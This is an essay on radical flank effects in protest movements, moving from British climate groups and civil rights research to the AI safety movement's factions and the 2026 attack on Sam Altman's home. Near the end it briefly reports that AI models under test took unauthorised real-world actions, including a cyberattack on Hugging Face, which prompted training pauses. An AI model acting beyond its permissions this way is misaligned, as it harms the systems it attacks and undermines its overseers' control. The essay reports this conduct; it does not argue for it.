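On 1 May 2019, less than a week after Extinction Rebellion's April protests ended, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. In June, Parliament changed the legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. The protests may have contributed to both decisions, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The declaration is easier to credit to the protesters than the law is, although schoolchildren were also striking over the climate that spring, and it was only a non-binding motion. The law had been in preparation for longer. In October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch, the government asked its official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, when Britain should reach net zero, after a United Nations panel of scientists reported on the dangers of more than 1.5°C of warming. The day after the Commons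 vote, the committee recommended 2050. Prime Minister Theresa May, who was about to leave office, may also have wanted a legacy.

The protests probably made the law easier to pass, but they did not start the process, and Parliament chose a date 25 years later than Extinction Rebellion had demanded. Public opinion and political allies in Britain already favoured the change in 2019, and research on American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements, cited by Berglund and colleagues, suggests that protest rarely changes policy without both kinds of support.

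### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil wanted attention and got it. In October 2022 its activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery, and the following July they interrupted Wimbledon and other sporting events. In a survey of 250 people that month, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it was demanding.

The newspapers were part of the reason. Berglund and colleagues found that only about 14% of the articles mentioning Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. In the 60 articles they read closely, the share that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. The Daily Mail, which covered the group more than any other paper, often called its members "eco-zealots". It was kinder to people who sawed down the cameras that enforced a charge on polluting cars in London, so its hostility to Just Stop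 Oil seems to have been more about the cause than the lawbreaking.

Even so, the number of articles about the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The Labour Party had come out against new licences, while the Conservative government defended them and called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

Public opinion then moved against the activists' demand. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by the end of July 42% thought the government was right to issue them and 27% thought it was wrong. Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused this, because most people did not know what the group wanted. Most of the change came from Conservative voters, who had been hearing ministers say that Britain needed its own gas after Russia invaded Ukraine.

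This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't entirely clear the group. A voter could turn against the ban because ministers kept linking it to people who interrupted the tennis, without learning what those people were demanding. Opinion had returned to roughly its earlier position by February 2025, so any damage was temporary. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other climate groups that used civil disobedience, though they report plenty that is unflattering to Just Stop Oil.

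Labour won the 2024 election and kept its promise to ban new licences. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil said it had achieved its demand and would end its disruptive protests. No one can say whether Labour would have adopted the policy without the group. Protest had also become riskier. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five activists, including Hallam, to between four and five years in prison for planning the November 2022 motorway blockade. Dale Vince, a green energy businessman who had given the group more than £340,000, stopped donating in October 2023 because he thought its protests were feeding the Conservatives' "culture-war narrative".

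### New laws against protest

Parliament passed two laws that made disruptive protest riskier. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. The Public Order Act 2023 created new offences, including locking oneself to an object and interfering with major roads or railways.

Just Stop Oil cannot have prompted the earlier law, because the government introduced the bill in March 2021, before the group existed. Extinction Rebellion's blockades are a more likely cause, along with other protests such as those of 2020, when a crowd in Bristol pulled down a slave trader's statue. Climate protests have a stronger link to the later law. In November 2021, two months after Insulate Britain's first blockades, ministers tried to add several of the new offences to the earlier bill. The House of Lords rejected them, and the government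 brought them back the following year.

Ministers also cited Just Stop Oil when they argued for tougher powers, and the police used those powers mainly against its members. Berglund and colleagues accept that the group may have been somewhat counterproductive in this respect, but think it unfair to blame people for their own repression. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the likely effect was still to make disruptive protest more dangerous for every other movement.

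Public attitudes depended heavily on the question, and people were harsher towards a group they already disliked than towards its methods in general. In February 2022, 63% of people supported the plans to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. When the 2023 survey asked about punishment for "non-violent but disruptive protest" without naming a group, only 29% chose prison. But when a 2024 poll asked about Just Stop Oil's activists, most people welcomed the long sentences.

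### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Just Stop Oil could be this unpopular and still help organisations such as Friends of the Earth. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", argued in 1984 that radical groups had helped moderate ones in the American civil rights movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine for activists, cites his work in support of groups like Just Stop Oil.

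Haines studied the outside income of seven civil rights organisations, which he ranked from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's later book on the subject, which covers 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the two most radical organisations received less. Haines concluded that radicals had frightened white donors into supporting the moderates. He made a similar argument about Congress, which passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act when many Black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual change.

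The data are weak. Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. He also had no income figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although he thought these groups had done much to make moderates look acceptable. Donors may have had other reasons to give in the 1960s, such as television footage of police attacking peaceful marchers. Some may also have moved their money from radical organisations to moderate ones after 1965, which would have raised the moderates' income without raising the movement's total.

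A more general problem with historical evidence of this kind is that the moderates' success may cause the radicalism, since a group may become radical because a moderate rival is attracting all the support. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) also point out that researchers have mostly looked for positive effects in American movements. In their own study of mass nonviolent campaigns, they found that having armed groups alongside a campaign had no significant effect on whether it succeeded.

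### Experiments with invented groups

Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect by randomly assigning who hears about the radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two such experiments in the United States, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about an invented activist group whose aims and methods were either moderate or radical. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

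In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.15 out of 100 among people who had just read about radical methods and 69.31 among those who had read about moderate ones. The standard deviation was about 27.8, so the 3.84-point difference was about 0.14 standard deviations. As a rough guide, an effect of that size would raise a group's support from 50% of the public to about 55%. The effect in the animal rights experiment was the same size.

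Only the radical group's methods affected the moderates. In the climate experiment, it made no significant difference whether the radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year or a fifteen-year phase-out in cars and heating. The researchers suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they ask for. If so, a lawful group with sweeping aims may do little to make its moderate allies look reasonable.

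Radical methods helped the moderate groups but hurt the groups that used them. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's score fell by 0.95 of a point on a seven-point scale, while the moderate group's rose by 0.24.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea with invented newspaper articles in Britain and the United States. The British article described two groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food, and the American one described a campaign against fracking. Some participants read about two peaceful groups, and others read about a peaceful group and a violent one. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British study with Americans.

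| | Participants | What the radical group did | Gain for the moderate group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simpson and colleagues, animal rights** | 1,116 | Blocked traffic, threw animal blood, sometimes advocated violence | 0.14 |
| **Simpson and colleagues, climate** | 1,656 | Damaged property, threw stones and bottles at employees' cars | 0.14 |
| **Dasch and colleagues, Britain** | 485 | Harassed people, injured a security guard | 0.50 |
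| **Dasch and colleagues, United States** | 455 | Rioted, vandalised the mayor's house | 0.16 (not significant) |
| **Kane, United States** | 127 | Same as in the British study | 0.03 (not significant) |

These results disagree less than they seem to. Kane's estimate comes from only 127 people, so it is uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction. It is compatible with an effect of 0.14 but hard to reconcile with one as large as 0.50. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.14 would take about 1,600 people, and only the climate experiment had that many. The true effect is probably positive and small, and the British result of 0.50 looks too high.

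Dasch and colleagues also found that the contrast could hurt the radicals. In the American study, the violent group lost 0.54 standard deviations of support when it appeared beside a peaceful group instead of another violent one. In the British study, it lost little. One possible reason is that participants in the American study read that the two groups had split over tactics, while those in the British study read nothing about a shared history. If so, a public schism might hurt the radicals more than it helps the moderates, but nobody has tested this directly.

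All of these experiments made the contrast between moderate and radical groups easy to see. Participants read about both groups within minutes, and no politician or newspaper tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that opponents who link moderates to radicals could weaken or reverse the effect. British ministers attempted something like this when they tied Labour to Just Stop Oil.

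### The motorway survey

The experiments also provide little evidence about peaceful disruption, because the fictional radicals damaged property, threatened people or hurt them, whereas Just Stop Oil activists mostly sat in roads. The best evidence about a real, nonviolent blockade comes from November 2022, when the group's activists climbed gantries above the M25 over several days to stop traffic.

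Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and two colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before the blockade and again afterwards. Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, which lobbies and campaigns lawfully, and to support it more. The change was slight, and Berglund and colleagues say it supports the theory only "to a very small extent".

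Questioning the same people twice is better than comparing two different samples, because any change must be a change in those people. But everyone in Britain could hear about the blockade, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. A United Nations climate summit took place in Egypt at the same time. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both, and the summit alone might have made them warmer towards Friends of the Earth. The survey also covered only one moderate organisation and could not show whether the gain lasted.

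### Support for the cause

A moderate group can become more popular while opinions on policy stay the same. In both experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical methods made no difference to participants' answers about wider issues such as climate policy or eating less meat. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, also found no loss of support in three polls of about 2,000 people each, which it commissioned in the spring of 2022 while Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion were disrupting London and the oil industry.

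Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed it with paint. The blockade made people dislike the activists but did not reduce their support for the climate movement or for action on climate change. That is reassuring for moderates, but none of these studies found that disruption increased support for a policy.

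Research on real violence is less reassuring. Among the studies that Dasch and colleagues review, one found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and another found that the Green Party received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. But in a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, conservatives living near a mixture of peaceful and violent protests seemed more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals. The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Someone may vote against a party because of sabotage without changing their opinion about pollution.

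How the news describes a protest may matter as well. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that people's judgements of climate activism were linked to both activists' tactics and the media's framing of them. It also found that these judgements were linked to whether people would support climate action that required personal sacrifice. Most experiments ask only for opinions and don't test whether people would make such a sacrifice.

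The findings have led to advice that looks contradictory. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may gain by stressing how their methods differ from the radicals'. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, which summarises a 2025 review, recommends that moderates and radicals both emphasise the messages they share. A moderate organisation could follow both recommendations by condemning a blockade while repeating the demand behind it. This would be easier for Friends of the Earth, which was always separate from Just Stop Oil, than it was for members of the Clamshell Alliance.

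All of this research concerns public support, but a radical group may also help moderates by making officials or companies more willing to negotiate with them, as the pickets outside McDonald's may have done for EDF. Surveys of the public cannot detect this effect, and researchers cannot easily run randomized experiments on how government ministers respond to blockades.

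## AI safety from the 2023 extinction statement to mid-2026

In May 2023, people who would later oppose one another in public signed a 22-word statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the most capable systems, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research had helped make those systems possible.

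The statement warned of a danger without proposing a remedy, which is probably why so many people could agree to it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. None of the three company heads signed that letter.

### The older quarrel with AI ethics

Another dispute, already several years old, was over whether talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI is causing now, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Many AI ethics researchers, who study such harms, thought it did. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes two leading figures on the other side, who spoke to journalists in 2023. Hinton called the possibility of AI replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, FLI's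 co-founder, said that once everyone was extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Silva also used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by subject. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4%), and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the model had to put each paper in one category and only Silva's definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, even if a safety researcher wrote it.

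The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics was more like the separation at Love Canal, where tenants and homeowners campaigned apart because they needed different things. It was not a schism, because the two fields had never shared an organisation. The ethics researchers spoke for people AI had already harmed, so their cause was more personally salient than extinction.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 FLI published another statement, this one demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but no head of a leading American AI company did.

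Tegmark argued that AI safety consisted of two camps. People in one want to build superintelligence safely, usually because they think someone will build it anyway and would rather it were their own company or country. People in the other think nobody should be racing to build it. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 statement, and he thought the new statement separated them.

Signatures are a cruder test than this suggests, and Tegmark was judging people by their response to his own organisation's statement. Someone could decline to sign because they thought a ban was unenforceable, even if they didn't want to build superintelligence. And because the ban had conditions for lifting it, someone who hoped to build superintelligence safely in a few decades could sign sincerely. Still, the company heads had called AI an extinction risk but were unwilling to endorse a ban. Health groups in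 tobacco control similarly agreed about the danger of smoking but fell out over the terms of a deal.

FLI also found new allies. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, FLI's head of communications lists some of the people who endorsed a later declaration on AI policy, including the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. These new allies did not necessarily share the fear of extinction. The coalition gained populists but lost company heads as its demands became more definite.

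### PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI

Three campaign groups formed in 2023 and 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* compares their tactics. Transformer is a newsletter that depends on money from some of the largest AI safety funders, though it has published both supporters and critics of the movement.

| | PauseAI | Stop AI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 |
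| **Main aim** | A temporary pause in training the most powerful systems, under an international treaty | No artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) | No superintelligence, starting with politicians' recognition of the extinction risk |
| **Methods** | Lawful protests, letters to politicians | Blockades, hunger strikes | Private briefings, advertising, sponsored videos |
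| **Willing to break the law?** | No | Yes, without violence | No |

All three have sweeping aims, so they differ more clearly in their methods than in their demands. ControlAI grew out of an AI start-up, Conjecture, and does not organise demonstrations. It once flew a blimp over an international AI summit, but its main achievement by late 2025 was persuading British members of Parliament to sign a statement about extinction. It also pays popular video makers. The Inquirer reports that one of the resulting videos got 1.6 million views, while ControlAI's own channel had about 8,000 in total.

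Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist. Two early participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI likewise says its leaders would not let the two men take illegal action, so they founded Stop AI. The split was small and over methods, much like Russell's departure from CND.

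Reichstadter brought his methods to the AI safety movement from earlier activism. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. In February 2025 police arrested him and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's.

Stop AI was also hostile to moderates. One of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and have funded much AI safety research. The protester called a speaker, who chaired the trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer. Another protester shouted at an event with Bengio. One of Stop AI's best-known supporters was Émile Torres, who, along with the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, has argued that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in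 eugenics. Torres rejected the movement's philosophy but supported its most disruptive group, perhaps because both Torres and the group distrusted the people who worked with AI companies.

### The threat of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies.

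No attack on the offices followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026, so no court had tested these accusations by then. Stop AI later said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025.

Stop AI and Torres denounced Kirchner's alleged actions. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI named. Both accounts can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI was founded.

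### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that he travelled there to kill Altman and tried to break the building's glass doors with a chair. It says officers found him with kerosene and a document that advocated killing AI executives and listed names and addresses.

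The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists state charges, including arson. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports his plea to the state charges in May.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder". According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that she had handed over what she intended to use. Police also searched for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a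 late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing in the case for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

### Who was to blame, and what changed?

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none with an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would.

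Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

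One case cannot settle whether such warnings radicalise people. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is weak evidence of how a healthy person would react to the same warnings. If Stop AI's account is right, its ban on violent talk kept him off the forum but may also have meant that nobody there was arguing with him. Climate activists have for years described their cause as a matter of survival, yet, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out, oil executives have not faced the level of violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

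Nobody appears to have measured how either incident affected public opinion or policy. Transformer collected jokes and messages of support for the attacker from Reddit and Instagram, but the people who post them are not a representative sample of the public. The experiments on radical flanks are a poor guide to these effects because their participants could easily tell the groups apart, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI had to explain that they were separate organisations and that neither was connected to the suspect.

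### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Seven months before the attack, the policy writer Anton Leicht had warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that protesters' mistakes would damage everyone who worked on AI safety. Most of that work had been an "inside game" of research at frontier labs, jobs in government and quiet lobbying. Some advocates had begun to think this was failing and wanted public pressure instead.

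Leicht's main objection is that useful policy demands change too quickly for a movement to follow. If campaigners had rallied people behind a limit on the computing used to train a model, that limit would have restrained developers less once they found ways to improve models after the main training. Experts can quickly drop an outdated demand, but Leicht expects many people who have marched for it to see the change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no similar way to tell whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

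A movement could fracture this way without any increase in fear. The evidence from the earlier cases is mixed. SANE divided badly when it moved from opposing nuclear tests to opposing the Vietnam War, but the freeze campaign moved from a full freeze to a test ban without a comparable split. A test ban was already part of the freeze demand, which probably made the change easier to accept.

Leicht also worries about guilt by association. He accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct. In AI safety, the same donors may support both protesters and policy experts, and people move between the two groups, so opponents can easily link the two. FLI, for example, is PauseAI's largest funder and also lobbies for legislation.

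Shared funding could even discredit genuine support. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks the public opposition impressed senators because it seemed spontaneous. If AI safety donors had paid to organise it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial.

Lehane's comments after the attack on Altman's home support part of this warning. But the suspect's apparent link to AI safety was through its ideas and public forums. A Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book about superintelligence. Even if donors had refused to fund any protest group, critics could still have blamed the book.

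### PauseAI's reply

PauseAI argues that experts already have good proposals but politicians have little reason to adopt them. At a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but said she needed more public support. PauseAI thinks a frightening event could suddenly make strict regulation possible, but that the opportunity might last only weeks, so campaigners who started recruiting after the event would be too late.

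Protest surged after Chernobyl only where a movement was already active, which gives this argument some support. But the Clamshell Alliance was ready when the Three Mile Island accident happened and still gained little from it.

PauseAI also allows for its demands to change, since it regards a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and says it would support a better policy if one appeared. In the meantime, it wants one demand that people can remember. National branches run their own campaigns but must follow common principles, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. This gives it more control than Extinction Rebellion had over the activists who climbed onto a train in London, but thousands of members might still reject a new demand.

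PauseAI was still small. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In mid-2026 it said its money would run out in October. Governments could also act without it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, though no mass movement had asked for that. PauseAI responded that the next official can easily reverse a decision that lacks public support.

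Others want a much broader movement. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance and data centres, but not to hear wealthy technologists discuss extinction. Leicht expects such a coalition to drop extinction from its demands. McCoy answers that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that those laws will leave out concerns without an organised constituency. The June 12 Coalition of 1982 had a similar dispute, but its newcomers wanted to narrow the agenda, whereas newcomers to AI safety might broaden it.

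### Working as a moderate

Moderates had some early success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with helping to secure transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 AI order and safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump revoked Biden's order less than two years later.

Some safety researchers also think moderate work improves their judgement. A researcher who wants a company to adopt a cheap safety measure has to convince engineers who know the system and will point out mistakes, whereas a campaigner can persuade the public with a weaker argument. One PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning disputes that activists ignore technical details, but admits it has become harder to have a real conversation with people at frontier labs.

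This access has a drawback, as it did for ACT UP's experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies.

A more serious charge is that moderates conceal what they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, but asks Congress only for better whistleblower protection. A senator could reasonably infer from such a modest request that the danger is also modest. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* illustrates the problem using the example of explorers in a collapsing cave, some of whom want to go deeper while others want to leave. When a third group suggests wearing helmets and continuing slowly, leaving starts to look extreme.

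The example persuades partly because its readers know the cave is collapsing. In reality, moderates and radicals often disagree about the danger itself, and someone who asks for helmets may sincerely think helmets are enough. A researcher who asks for what Congress might pass is not being dishonest if they give the one-in-five estimate when asked, but avoiding the question to seem reasonable is misleading.

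Moderate proposals can fail too. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that mainly required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and submit to audits. Several AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The bill still got much further than any proposal for a pause had, so the veto does not quite support the conclusion some campaigners drew, that they might as well ask for a pause.

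Moderates have also excluded people whose language seemed dangerous. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after he started, when recordings emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down. He later started another organisation to warn the public about extinction.

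### Splits before public fear

All of these divisions came before widespread public fear of extinction. The quarrel with AI ethics began before the 2023 statement, Stop AI broke away in 2024, and Tegmark described his two camps in 2025. Around that time, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

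People became warier of AI in general. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. By the spring of 2026, American voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about the immigration enforcement agency ICE, according to an NBC News poll. But people can dislike AI because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills, without expecting it to kill them. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

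Activists may have been frightened much earlier than the public. Elmore and the founders of Stop AI all warned that AI endangered everyone's lives, but they disagreed about whether to break the law. Fear may have made them work harder, but it does not explain why they chose different methods. Reichstadter's history of civil disobedience better explains his choice. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, had been frustrated by a brief PauseAI protest. He told Transformer that one day was not enough to put pressure on a company. His complaint was about effectiveness, though a belief that time is short may have made him less patient.

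The newcomer account does not fit the break between PauseAI and Stop AI either, because Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI's small early membership. It may fit later recruits better. A co-founder of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. When new members bring up data centres, the branch's organisers try to stick to the facts and steer the conversation back to extinction.

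## AI safety since July 2026

Data centres are the part of AI closest to many people's homes, though PauseAI's Australian organisers may prefer to talk about extinction. Since July 2026, a growing number of employees at frontier labs have publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. Several pollsters have asked separately about people's own lives and about society, so it is possible to check whether the public has started to see AI as a danger to themselves.

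### Worry for oneself and worry for society

Three polls from early 2026 found that Americans are more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally: Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026).

| | Society | Themselves |
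|---|---|---|
| **Pew Research Center, February** | 40% expect a negative effect over 20 years | 31% expect a negative effect over 20 years |
| **Quinnipiac University Poll, March** | 70% expect fewer jobs | 30% of workers are concerned about their own job |
| **Balara, April** | 56% think AI hurts job creation | 30% think it hurts their own lives |

Workers can correctly predict that AI will reduce the number of jobs and still correctly expect to keep their own. If AI eliminates one job in ten, both predictions are right for nine in ten workers.

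The share of workers concerned that AI could make their job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup's figure rose similarly, by seven points in a year to 27%, although Gallup asked about technology in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a higher figure, 41%, in the spring, but its question also covered cuts to hours.

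The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but 60% of the heavy users still opposed a data centre nearby.

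In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents of data centres gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. A data centre has a specific location and may affect people's bills, so it is easier to identify who has a grievance than it is with superintelligence. In August, residents booed and shouted at a hearing about a proposed data centre in Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026).

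In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not seem very concerned about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% ranked AI that high, so those who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely to prioritize the issue.

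The insiders' warnings in September may have changed this, but there is little sign that people's expectations for themselves have shifted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of running short of money. The risk has become more personal since 2025, but mainly as a threat to jobs and neighbourhoods.

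AI ethics researchers have long worried that talk of extinction distracts from harms like these. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence that people do not simply swap one fear for the other, but weaker evidence about Congress or newspapers, which have limited time and space.

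The two kinds of worry also differ politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the Annenberg survey, by contrast, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed data centres in their area. A movement built on fear of extinction could therefore end up tied to one party, as the nuclear freeze campaign did.

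### Warnings from inside the labs

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic and OpenAI later took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions that models they were testing had taken in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

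On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A few days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

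Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure it acts as people intend). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Leo Gao, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, said that AI "might kill everyone".

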